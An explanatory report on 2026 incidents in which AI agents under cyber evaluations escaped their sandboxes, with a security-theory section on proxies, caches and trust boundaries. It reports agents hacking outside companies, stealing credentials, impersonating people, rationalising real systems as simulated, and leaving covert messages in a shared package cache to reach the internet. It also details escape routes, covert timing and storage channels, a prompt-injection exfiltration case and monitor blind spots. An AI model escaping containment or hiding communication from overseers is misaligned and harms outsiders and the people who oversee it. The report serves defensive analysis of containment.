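Anthropic's search in July missed a further incident because the AI agent used to find the relevant records overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In one run, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a conflicting network address. The model tried to quit the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working. It tried to quit seven more times during the run. It also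 broke into a third party's machine, took passwords and read someone's personal information.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

### Anthropic's change of mind

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment (a fault in the models' own aims or dispositions). It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulated. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic withdrew much of that defence because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now also blamed biased reasoning, in which a model explains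 away evidence that would require it to stop, and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic took the outputs the model had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for only about 1 percent of its actions.

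Anthropic also replayed parts of the three incidents it had disclosed in July, both with the original evidence and with changes to it. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69 percent of the unaltered replays. Adding a record that showed a long-established business made almost no difference. A banner forbidding access cut the rate to about 23 percent, and nearly all the remaining cases involved reading rather than tampering. An explicit note from the operator cut the rate to zero. The research model, whose decision to stop had looked reassuring in July, stopped in only 5.5 percent of replays from the same point.

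These replays begin in the middle of an attack, so some of the bad behaviour may come from the model continuing what it had already started. Anthropic acknowledges this, and its data suggest the effect is large. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when researchers reminded it of the task's limits immediately before a harmful action, but only 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

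Anthropic found no sign that the models coordinated with each other, hid what they had done or pursued goals beyond the exercise. It also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The models still behaved badly, but an ordinary network block would have prevented them from harming outsiders.

### One vendor, four AI companies

OpenAI, Meta and Google have confirmed similar incidents in tests that Irregular ran. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one in which a model mistook a real website for a fictional target with the same name. That incident was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Irregular.

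Meta confirmed on August 5 that its Muse Spark model had exploited a security flaw at another company. Gold reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that a Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular".

Google confirmed on September 18 that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It stopped each time once it had identified the company as real. Google said it hadn't needed to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). This overstates how well the checks worked, because the model stopped only after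 getting into each company's systems.

Irregular attributes the disclosures to one underlying issue in a single evaluation scenario. That may be true of the name clash, which affected several of Irregular's customers. But this explanation doesn't fit Anthropic's account, in which the incidents arose in different challenges and some had nothing to do with a company's name.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, found the explanation of the name clash inconsistent. He told The Record (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*) that Irregular had in effect offered three causes: a failed check, a domain too obscure to find, and the chance that someone registers a matching domain after the test is built. Irregular's plan to recheck names before each run would directly address only the last of these. The plan is still sensible because even a carefully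 chosen fictional name can later become a real company's address, though a name clash can do little harm if the sandbox can't reach that company.

### Flawed software and misunderstood boundaries

OpenAI's package cache failed because of a flaw unknown to its maker, so the breach could have happened even if OpenAI had configured everything as planned. In Irregular's environments, containment failed because the models used a connection that was already open.

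Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and says neither knew about it. An unnamed source told Sabin that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for these tests, which normally had internet access. Exactly what each side believed isn't clear from these accounts. But when one company writes the prompt and another builds the network, each can easily assume the other has closed the connection.

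A connection test might fix the problem of unintended internet access, though better software wouldn't. Before a run begins, a script can try to reach a few outside addresses and cancel the run if any of them respond. The script has to do this from every machine the agent might take over, not just the one where the agent starts. In the exercise, the research model and the early Opus 4.6 began at points that were supposed to have no internet access, but got out through other machines that had it, a case of transitive access. Anthropic now wants testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to let the model look for weaknesses under close supervision.

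Reading transcripts afterwards is a much less reliable way to find an open connection. Anthropic's original search found harmful intrusions in six of 141,006 runs. A random sample of 1 percent of the transcripts would have had only about a 6 percent chance of including any of them. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. It has since acknowledged that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

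The difference affects which safeguards are worth paying for. Physical disconnection protects against unknown flaws in a proxy, but it would be an expensive way to fix a setting that nobody checked. Even a perfect checklist of settings, however, would not have stopped the agents that exploited OpenAI's package cache.

### Whether tests need the live internet

Irregular's Dan Lahav wants tests to resemble real threats as closely as possible. Real attackers use the internet, so Irregular says controlled internet access is sometimes critical to a realistic test.

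Irregular sells such tests, and its own errors caused the incidents that prompted the debate. It benefits if people see internet access as a necessity to manage better rather than a risk it should have avoided. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and AISI, a government body that sells no tests, had made the same choice.

AISI gave agents open internet access in tests that began on July 25, 2026, partly so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and posed as several people to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI noticed only on July 28, when its general security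 monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic, and it stopped the tests within about an hour.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so no boundary failed in this case. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. It now requires a specific justification for internet access.

Critics of live internet access want to protect outsiders who, like Hugging Face, never agreed to take part. TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) notes that security researchers have isolated sandboxes for a generation so that whatever runs inside, including malware, can't damage anything else. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called keeping models off the internet during tests a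 matter of "basic control measures". A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) described misconfigurations with testing partners as "unacceptable" and called for federal containment requirements.

According to Semafor's source, Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them. Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, told TNW that "we can't put this genie back in the box", since companies are already testing models on the internet, but a company can disconnect its next test whatever happened in the last one.

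The stronger argument for internet access depends on what a test needs. Testers can store ordinary web pages and copy in the tools an attacker would download, although a badly chosen set of tools could make a model look weaker than it is. But they can't copy how live services and real people would respond, and those services and people are also what a test is most likely to harm.

### A simulated internet

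Testers could instead build a simulated internet, with fictional companies, working sign-up pages and passwords planted for the model to find. This should measure hacking ability fairly well, because a model can show its skill on an imitation server with realistic flaws. It may also hold back less if the test appears harmless. The main loss is variety. Testers can't imitate every service an attacker might use, so a clever attack could fail because a site it needs is missing.

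Simulation works much less well for predicting how a model would treat real people. Anthropic built simulated versions of this summer's incidents, in which an automated auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. But in every harmful run, the model's reasoning had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. The results therefore can't show how often these models would attack something they knew was real.

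Simulations may also make accidents worse. During its incident, the research model spent about 50,000 tokens examining the internet and concluded that what it had reached was a sealed replica. Anthropic suspects that models tend to conclude this because so much of their training takes place in simulations. If so, a developer that relies more on imitation websites could make its model do more damage when someone leaves a real connection open. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" in their prompts rather than telling the model that it has no access. If the isolation fails, the instruction still applies, but a statement that the model has no access would be false and would give it a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

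For tests that need the live internet, Anthropic will consider exceptions case by case, depending on whether it can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task. Its new monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Another new monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Anthropic ran these checks on attacks it already knew about, so they are limited evidence of how well the monitors would handle a new one.

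Most tests of hacking ability could use copied tools and simulated targets with some loss of realism, so the case for live access is narrow. A live connection puts outsiders at risk from an experiment they know nothing about, so testers who want one should have to show what they would learn from it that they couldn't learn from a simulation.

### Letting evaluators in

Isolation can also make outside scrutiny harder. Independent evaluators need access to models before release, often without the usual safeguards. To provide it, a developer can either connect the model to the evaluators' environment or bring the evaluators into its own.

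A connection lets evaluators use their own tools and keep their test questions secret from the developer. It also creates another environment that someone has to seal. The incidents at Irregular and AISI all happened in environments outside the developers' control.

In autumn 2026, developers gave some evaluators more internal access. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

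OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays.

Embedded evaluators are easier to reconcile with an air gap because they can work on machines inside it, so the developer doesn't have to connect the model to another organisation's network. Their findings can leave as a written report that a person has read, which fits the CNSS idea of a reliable human review at the boundary. But the developer has an interest in what that review removes. It may reasonably redact details to protect the model's weights or a customer's data, but it could also hide an embarrassing failure, which would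 defeat the purpose of the assessment. Outsiders will find it hard to tell why something was redacted.

Evaluators embedded with a developer also depend more on the developer's records and tools. AISI worked in its own environment, detected its incident with its own security monitoring, and published the number of actions and the models involved. An embedded evaluator who receives an incomplete set of transcripts may never know that some are missing.

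METR's agreement to investigate the Anthropic incidents is meant to deal with this by giving METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowing Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend. Before METR published anything, Anthropic discovered the January intrusion while preparing transcripts for the investigation. Without an outside investigator, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find it.

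Evaluators who work inside an isolated environment also need their own software there. Unless someone carries it in by hand, it will probably arrive through a proxy or package cache, as most software in these environments does.

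## Proxies, caches and the trust boundary

A trust boundary is the line where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. In an AI research environment, the barrier includes the package cache as well as the sandbox where the agent's code runs, because the cache acts on the sandbox's requests with its own internet access. Computer scientists worked out most of the theory behind this in the 1970s and 1980s, when they were concerned about dishonest users of shared computers.

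### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Its existing defences mostly kept outsiders away from the machines. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) dealt with the harder problem of a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can run any program. An agent in a sandbox starts from much the same position as that user.

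Anderson's proposed defence was a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. A working version has to meet three requirements:

1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. Every access goes through it.
3. It is small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely.

Designers often exempt some programs from the checks. Anderson counts any such program as part of the security apparatus, so it must also be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. In GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers, the hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the operating system did most of its work with that check switched off. The whole operating system therefore became the security mechanism, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to analyse completely.

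Testers had broken into GCOS III several times. Anderson put little weight on such tests even when testers found no way in, because the system's security was then still unknown.

A system's *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that has to work correctly for its security policy to hold. Anything outside the base can be faulty or hostile without breaking the policy. Containment software is the software part of a sandbox's trusted computing base.

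A proxy with internet access is like one of Anderson's exempt programs, because the firewall blocks the sandbox's connections but lets the proxy's through. The proxy therefore belongs to the trusted computing base, even if the engineers who installed it thought of it as a convenience. Package caches also fit the size requirement poorly because they handle many file formats. The one OpenAI used is closed-source, according to GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026), so a customer can't easily analyze it.

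Anderson also saw that networks make the problem worse. Networked computers tend to accept each other's messages on the assumption that the sender is secure, so a malicious user who controls one machine may compromise them all. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) adds that the interaction between linked computers hides this danger because it appears safe. A package download is a good modern example because it looks like routine traffic.

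### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program leaking the data to its owner. It would be enough to forbid the program from calling any other program, a rule Lampson called total isolation. He rejected it as "quite impractical" because it forbids even calls to the operating system, which a program needs for ordinary work such as reading a file.

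Lampson's replacement was a rule of transitivity, under which a confined program may call a program that the customer doesn't trust only if the called program is confined too. Trusting a program here means believing that it won't leak the data or help any confined caller leak it.

Under this rule, engineers must either confine each service on a sandbox's allow-list as tightly as the sandbox or trust it. They can't fully confine a cache that fetches packages on demand, because it has to contact the internet, so they have to trust it. Any flaw in the cache may then be a flaw in the sandbox. The containment software therefore includes every program the sandbox can communicate with, unless that program is confined just as tightly.

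The exception is useful in practice because an agent that takes over a buggy package server still won't reach the internet if the server has no route out.

A program with honest developers can also be unsafe to trust. If it can't identify which requests to refuse, it can help a confined program leak information.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

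One user named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

The user could not have done this directly. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and its own directory permission, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. The code was correct when it was written, and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. A list of forbidden names would not have fixed this, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had good reason to write there.

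Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, unforgeable tokens that both identify a resource and grant permission to use it. The user hands the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user who has no capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that capability systems and ordinary access lists are fundamentally different, and gave the first formal definition of a program that is free of confused deputy attacks.

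MITRE's *CWE-441*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, applies Hardy's idea to proxies. An attacker who can't contact a target directly may be able to send a request through a program that can, and the request then appears to come from that program. The same thing can happen inside a single chip. In MITRE's example, a small processor isn't allowed to read certain secret registers, so it instructs the component that copies memory to read them and pass on the contents.

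MITRE notes that most flaws that need an active attacker arguably involve the attacker redirecting a program that already has permission to run code and open files. If so, a company choosing a proxy should pay at least as much attention to the proxy's permissions as to its record of bugs.

A package cache is a harder case than Hardy's compiler. The compiler should have used the user's own permission for the user's file. A cache exists to make connections that its callers can't make, so a cache limited to its callers' permissions would fetch nothing. The nearest equivalent to a capability is a separate permission for each registry the cache serves, with no general permission to open connections. An agent could still trick such a cache into sending a strange request to one of those registries, but not to any other address.

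### One package request

JFrog's *How Remote Repositories Work* describes the basic sequence in Artifactory, the cache that OpenAI used: fetch, store and serve. A single request can be broken down further into six steps. At each step, the cache has to interpret some input while holding some authority, and a flaw can let the caller use that authority.

1. The package installer in the sandbox sends a request. The cache parses the web address and the headers, all of which the caller chooses. Its process can already open files and connections on its own machine. A memory-safety flaw could let the caller run code with those permissions, and a path-traversal flaw could make the cache open a file outside its package store.

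2. The cache checks the caller's credential, usually a token. It parses the token, looks up what the owner may do, and often holds the secret key that makes tokens valid. An authentication flaw could let in a caller with no valid token, while a privilege-escalation flaw could turn an ordinary caller into an administrator.

3. The cache looks for a stored copy. It turns the package name into a database query and, for the index files that list available versions, checks whether its copy is recent enough. Google Cloud's caching service, for example, keeps Python index files for an hour and the equivalent JavaScript files for five minutes. The cache has authority to read everything it stores, which may include other teams' private packages. An injection flaw, in which the database treats part of the name as a command, could expose them.

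4. If the cache has no fresh copy, it contacts the public registry. It parses the registry's reply, including any redirect to another address. It uses its own route to the internet, and Artifactory can also log in to outside registries with its own tokens and certificates. The characteristic flaw is server-side request forgery, in which a caller gets the server to contact an address of the caller's choosing. OpenAI's agents used one in 2026.

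5. The cache stores the file. It computes a checksum, a short fingerprint of the contents, and may open the archive to read the package's description. Its authority is write access to a store from which every other sandbox reads. A flaw in how it unpacks archives could let a malicious package overwrite other files. In cache poisoning, an attacker gets the cache to store the wrong content under a trusted name, and later callers receive it.

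6. The cache sends the file and records the download. The installer in the sandbox may run code from the package as soon as it arrives, so whoever controls the reply can often control what runs there. A mistake in matching replies to requests could also give one caller another's private file.

A cache receives untrusted requests from the sandbox and untrusted packages written by strangers outside it. An agent in the sandbox that can also publish a package outside, as Claude Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's tests, may be able to supply both the request and the package that comes back.

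Even a flawless credential check can't distinguish between callers that present the same credential. OpenAI says many workloads in its environment shared one. A shared credential is easy to manage, but it makes it hard to trace a request to the run that sent it, and operators can't revoke it for one run without cutting off the rest.

JFrog's *Remote Repositories* describes two web addresses for each repository, one that fetches a missing file and another that returns only files already in the cache. Operators could limit sandboxes to the second address so that their ordinary requests wouldn't trigger outside fetches. The server would still be connected to the internet, though, and an agent that took over the server would have that connection.

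### Other services that sandboxes share

The same reasoning applies to other services that sandboxes commonly use. The table shows how each one typically works.

| Service | What it can reach | What it stores | Whether callers can write to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand package cache | Public registries, or the whole internet if nothing limits it | Packages, checksums, descriptions, download counts | Indirectly through requests, and directly if it lets them edit or delete entries |
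| Frozen package mirror | Nothing during the experiment | A fixed set of packages | No, if its storage is read-only |
| Web cache | Any site its rules permit | Pages and other replies | Indirectly, since each new request can add an entry |
| Container-image cache | Image registries such as Docker Hub | Complete sets of files for new containers | Indirectly, if sandboxes can request images |
| Name server | Other name servers, including ones that strangers run | Recent answers | Indirectly, through the names they look up |
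| Shared credential service | Whatever its passwords and tokens open | Those passwords and tokens | Normally no, but they can use its access |

The mirror is the easiest of these to make safe. Staff copy the files in before the experiment starts, so the server never needs an outside connection. JFrog stresses that Artifactory's remote repositories are proxies rather than mirrors, because they fetch files only on request. A mirror server still has to parse requests and may still have bugs, but an agent that exploited one would gain a machine with no outside connection.

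A web cache is riskier than a package cache because its callers can choose from far more destinations, and each request sends the text in its URL to whoever runs the site. *HTTP Caching*, the IETF's main standard for web caches, lists cache poisoning, timing attacks and the storage of sensitive information among its security considerations. A shared cache can also leak data through a simple misconfiguration. web.dev's *Improve security and privacy by updating HTTP Cache* warns that a cache may serve a logged-in user's response to someone who isn't logged in. *Security Considerations*, in the manual for the CacheControl caching library, advises programmers not to share one of its caches between users.

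Container images are easier to separate from the agent because the host machine normally fetches them before the sandbox starts, so code inside the sandbox needs no link to the image cache. But a poisoned image is more serious than a single poisoned package, since the image supplies all the files a new sandbox starts with.

Name servers are easy to forget because almost all network software depends on them. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) shows how data can leak through them. The sandbox in which ChatGPT runs code blocked direct connections to the internet but could still look up names. A lookup passes the requested name along a chain of name servers to the one responsible for that name, which an attacker can run. Check Point's researchers used the requested names to send data out of the sandbox and the answers to send commands in. OpenAI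 had already identified the underlying problem and finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026.

The name servers in this case worked as designed. They forwarded queries and returned answers, which was enough to get past the sandbox's block on outside connections. *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* (Willison, 2026) had reported in January that the same kind of container could also install packages through internal proxies and download selected public files through a privileged tool.

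A shared credential service lets a sandbox use an outside service without seeing the credential. The sandbox sends its request to a gateway, which adds the credential and forwards the request. This protects the credential from theft but not from misuse. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists a July 2026 case in which the gateway program 9router let remote callers use its stored credentials for outside providers without logging in. The entry classes the flaw partly as a confused deputy, and the developers fixed it in version 0.5.2.

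### Transitive access as a graph

An allow-list shows only the services a sandbox can connect to directly, so it misses transitive access, which is what the sandbox can reach indirectly through those services. A graph can show both, with a point for each program or network and an arrow from one point to another if the first can open a connection to the second.

Suppose a sandbox may contact a package cache and a store of datasets, and only the cache has an internet connection. The graph has three links:

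- sandbox → package cache
- sandbox → dataset store
- package cache → internet

A search for everything the sandbox might reach starts with the set R₀, which contains only the sandbox. Each step forms Rₖ₊₁ by adding to Rₖ every point that has an arrow from a point in Rₖ, and the search ends when a step adds nothing new. In this example, R₁ adds the package cache and the dataset store, and R₂ adds the internet. The sandbox has transitive access to any other point in the final set that it has no direct arrow to.

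The table shows how changing the links affects the result. Some rows include an extra link from the dataset store to the package cache, which might exist because the store installs its own software updates through the cache.

| Links in place | Allow-list entries | Can the sandbox reach the internet? |
|---|---|---|
| The original three | 2 | Yes |
| Without sandbox → dataset store | 1 | Yes |
| Without sandbox → package cache | 1 | No |
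| Without package cache → internet | 2 | No |
| With dataset store → package cache added | 2 | Yes |
| With that link added, and without sandbox → package cache | 1 | Yes |

A sandbox's allow-list might contain only a dataset store and a cache that is connected to the internet. Removing the dataset store from the list still leaves the sandbox able to reach the internet through the cache. Disconnecting the cache from the internet cuts the sandbox off without changing the list. If the dataset store can contact the cache, removing the cache from the list is not enough, because the sandbox can still reach it through the store. An engineer who checked only the sandbox's firewall rules would not see that path.

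Reachability describes the worst case. A path means an agent could get out if every program along it either forwards requests by design or has a flaw the agent can exploit. A simple relay and an elaborate package server look the same on the graph, though the server is much more likely to have such a flaw.

Shortening the list can still help when several entries have their own internet connections. Suppose, for illustration, that ten such services each have an independent 2 percent chance of containing a flaw that an agent will find. The chance that at least one has such a flaw is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. Removing five services lowers it to about 10 percent. If all ten run the same software, however, a single flaw may affect them all, and removing five would help much less.

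According to GitLab, a workload that can take over an allow-listed destination can reach everything that destination can reach. GitLab advises companies to limit a proxy's outgoing connections to the registries the proxy serves. It has a commercial interest because it sells software development tools, but the graph supports its advice. Replacing "package cache → internet" with "package cache → one registry" removes most of the destinations the cache can reach.

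The limit on which registries the cache can contact works only if something outside the cache, such as a separate firewall, enforces it. If the list of allowed registries is in the cache's own settings, an agent that takes over the cache can change it.

A registry can also carry data out, because people can publish packages there for others to install. The operator would have to block uploads as well, which would require the firewall to inspect requests and not just their destinations. That would complicate the firewall, which is itself part of the containment software.

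### Caches as shared memory

Sandboxes that share a server may be able to pass data through it even when no path leads to the internet. If two sandboxes can contact the same package server, one could send it data and the other could receive that data in a reply, even if the server can't contact anything itself. A graph of which machines can contact which doesn't show this route, because both arrows point towards the server and the replies travel back along the same connections.

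Catching this requires a different graph, whose arrows show how information flows. An arrow runs from a sandbox to the server if the sandbox can change something there, and from the server to a sandbox if the sandbox can read what was changed. Two sandboxes are connected if a path of arrows leads from one to the other.

Lampson listed several ways a confined program could pass information through a shared computer and sorted them into three kinds. *Storage channels* use anything that one program can write and another can read. *Legitimate channels* are intended outputs, such as the bill for running the program, whose amount could encode a few bits of secret data. *Covert channels* were never intended to carry information. For instance, one program can vary its load on the machine while another measures the resulting slowdown.

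A program that has permission only to read files may still be able to send messages. On some systems, a program cannot open a file for writing while another program has it open for reading. The reading program can therefore signal ones and zeros to the other by opening and closing files, without changing their contents.

Package caches offer many such opportunities. JFrog states that users can't add new packages to a remote repository, but they can remove stored copies. JFrog's *Saving and using third party dependencies* advertises "rich metadata and properties", meaning labels and notes attached to each package. JFrog's *Smart Remote Repositories* explains that Artifactory keeps download statistics, so even a plain download changes stored data.

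Sandboxes that share a cache can also pass messages through download speed. After one sandbox requests a package, the cache has a copy and usually answers the next request for it faster. If programs in two sandboxes agree on a list of 1,000 packages, one can send a message by requesting some and skipping the others, and the other can read it by timing the replies to its own requests. Each list can carry at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is enough for a password or a short instruction.

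Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point Research found a much more convenient channel in ChatGPT, a finding the company's *AI Research* page dates to September 8, 2026. OpenAI ran each account's code in separate containers that could not contact each other, but all of them installed software through the same internal copy of Artifactory, a package store. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, a container could attach a text label to an item in the store, and another account's container could read it moments later. The researchers called the result a "shared clipboard". Data too large for one label could be split across several.

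To steal data through the channel, an attacker first had to get the victim to paste in a malicious prompt or open a shared conversation, either of which directed ChatGPT to look for further instructions in the package store. In the demonstration, ChatGPT read the victim's email through a connected Gmail account and left it in the store for the attacker's session to collect. The victim saw only a normal reply. The channel had closed by the time Check Point completed its report, and OpenAI confirmed it had decommissioned the server, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*.

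The two containers could exchange the data without the internet, so blocking outside connections more strictly would not have closed the channel. The shared store was only part of the problem, because the attack also required a victim with something worth stealing and a model that followed the planted instructions.

In a research environment, the agents at both ends of a channel may be willing to cooperate. OpenAI's agents left each other notes in the package cache, first in files and later in directory names. A shared channel like this can spoil an experiment even if nothing escapes. In an illustrative example from OpenAI, an agent writes its answer to one test question into a web address on a shared page and asks other agents for the answer to another. If agents do this, their scores are no longer independent measurements of what each can do.

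Some of these channels are much easier to close than others. Steven Lipner, a member of Anderson's panel, replied to Lampson in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that engineers can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seems to reduce performance unreasonably. To hide every difference in timing, for example, a cache would have to delay each fast reply until it took as long as a slow one, which would remove much of the benefit of caching.

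Lampson suggested limiting how much a covert channel can carry when closing it is impractical. Like a cap on outgoing traffic, such a limit helps protect model weights but does much less to stop agents from sharing a password or a discovery. For storage channels, the surer remedy is to give each run its own copy of the package store, or a shared copy that no run can change.

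## How OpenAI's agents got out through a package cache in 2026

One server in OpenAI's research environment, the package cache, had several of these weaknesses. It could reach the internet, many workloads logged in to it with the same credential, and agents could write to it. Between May and July 2026, agents used the server to leave each other messages, then to reach the internet, and finally to attack another company.

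The fullest account is OpenAI's technical report of August 26, and other sources confirm only parts of it. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reconstructed the attack on its own systems from logs. JFrog, which makes the cache software, confirmed that the agents had found flaws it didn't know about. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from July 7 to July 13. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, but they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. OpenAI is the only source for most of what happened in May and June, and for its own response.

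### The environment

Each agent's container had no direct internet connection. It got software packages from Artifactory, a package cache made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own machines. OpenAI expected this setup to reduce outside access and make installation more reliable. Some workloads could also use a web cache.

OpenAI designed these controls to prevent uncontrolled outgoing traffic and connections to forbidden sites, and to let staff see what each model did on the network. The shared credential made it harder to see what each model did, and it also let agents write files to the server, which they didn't need to do to install packages. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) concludes that even an upload credential "left behind" can give agents a shared memory.

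### From a missing file to administrator control

On May 8, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. The network block made the files unreachable, so the agent couldn't do the task as written, which OpenAI hadn't intended. After reasoning about the problem for a long time, the agent tried server-side request forgery on Artifactory. The attempt failed but left a file on the server.

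Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, and left a note on Artifactory asking for it. From May 13, other agents found such notes and added their own, so the server became a message board. The shared credential already let them write to the server, so they didn't need a security flaw.

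By May 26, agents could use request forgery to reach the internet through Artifactory, partly thanks to information on the message board. On the same day, agents in another workload got online through the web cache. They found six publicly exposed Hugging Face logins and used one to set up a relay on Hugging Face's hosting service. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this activity to the July intrusion.

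Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. This didn't lead to a fix, and agents continued to do both throughout June.

The delay was harmful because OpenAI spent these weeks training the model that later drove the attack. OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply as the run went on. OpenAI thinks this probably made agents more likely to try the same thing during the July tests. If so, deleting the messages from the server would not have undone the model's learned tendency to look for them.

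On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym test used a previously unknown authentication flaw to turn the shared credential into an administrator's. They created accounts for themselves and within days had installed add-ons that ran commands on the server.

A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 because something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym test. They recognised that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents kept administrator control for another week.

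### Repairs that lasted less than two days

Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory crashed it. Responders investigating the outage the next day found an unauthorised account and the add-ons, and concluded that the agents had administrator control. OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It then built a replacement server, stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads, blocked the vulnerable part of the login system and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. On July 6 it reported the login flaw to JFrog.

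The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on July 6. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed later that day. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and at 00:06 on July 8 an agent reached the public bug tracker of Chromium, an open-source browser project. That was just under 47 hours after the server came online. (A timeline in OpenAI's accompanying blog post lists the rebuild under July 8, but the technical report gives the exact time.)

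The repairs withstood determined agents for less than 47 hours, because OpenAI had paused the cybersecurity tests for much of that period. The earliest transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed begin at about 21:00 on July 7, three hours before the connection to the bug tracker. Other agents may have started earlier that day, so the repairs held for between a few hours and a day after the tests resumed.

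The repairs fixed the flaw that responders had found, but they left in place the path from the agents through Artifactory to the internet, so the agents needed only another flaw to use it.

JFrog says OpenAI was running "a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event", but doesn't say which event it means. If it means the July 5 discovery, agents got out through the patched system almost at once. Patches fix only reported flaws, and this route depended on an unreported one.

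Anonymous access, a risky setting, probably helped the agents as well. According to JFrog's release notes, cited in The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026), an attacker could combine the flaws into a critical attack if the operator had enabled this setting. JFrog leaves it off by default and advises against it on production systems. OpenAI says that from July 8 agents used the rebuilt server without logging in, so the company had probably turned the setting on. If so, removing the shared credential achieved little, because agents no longer needed one.

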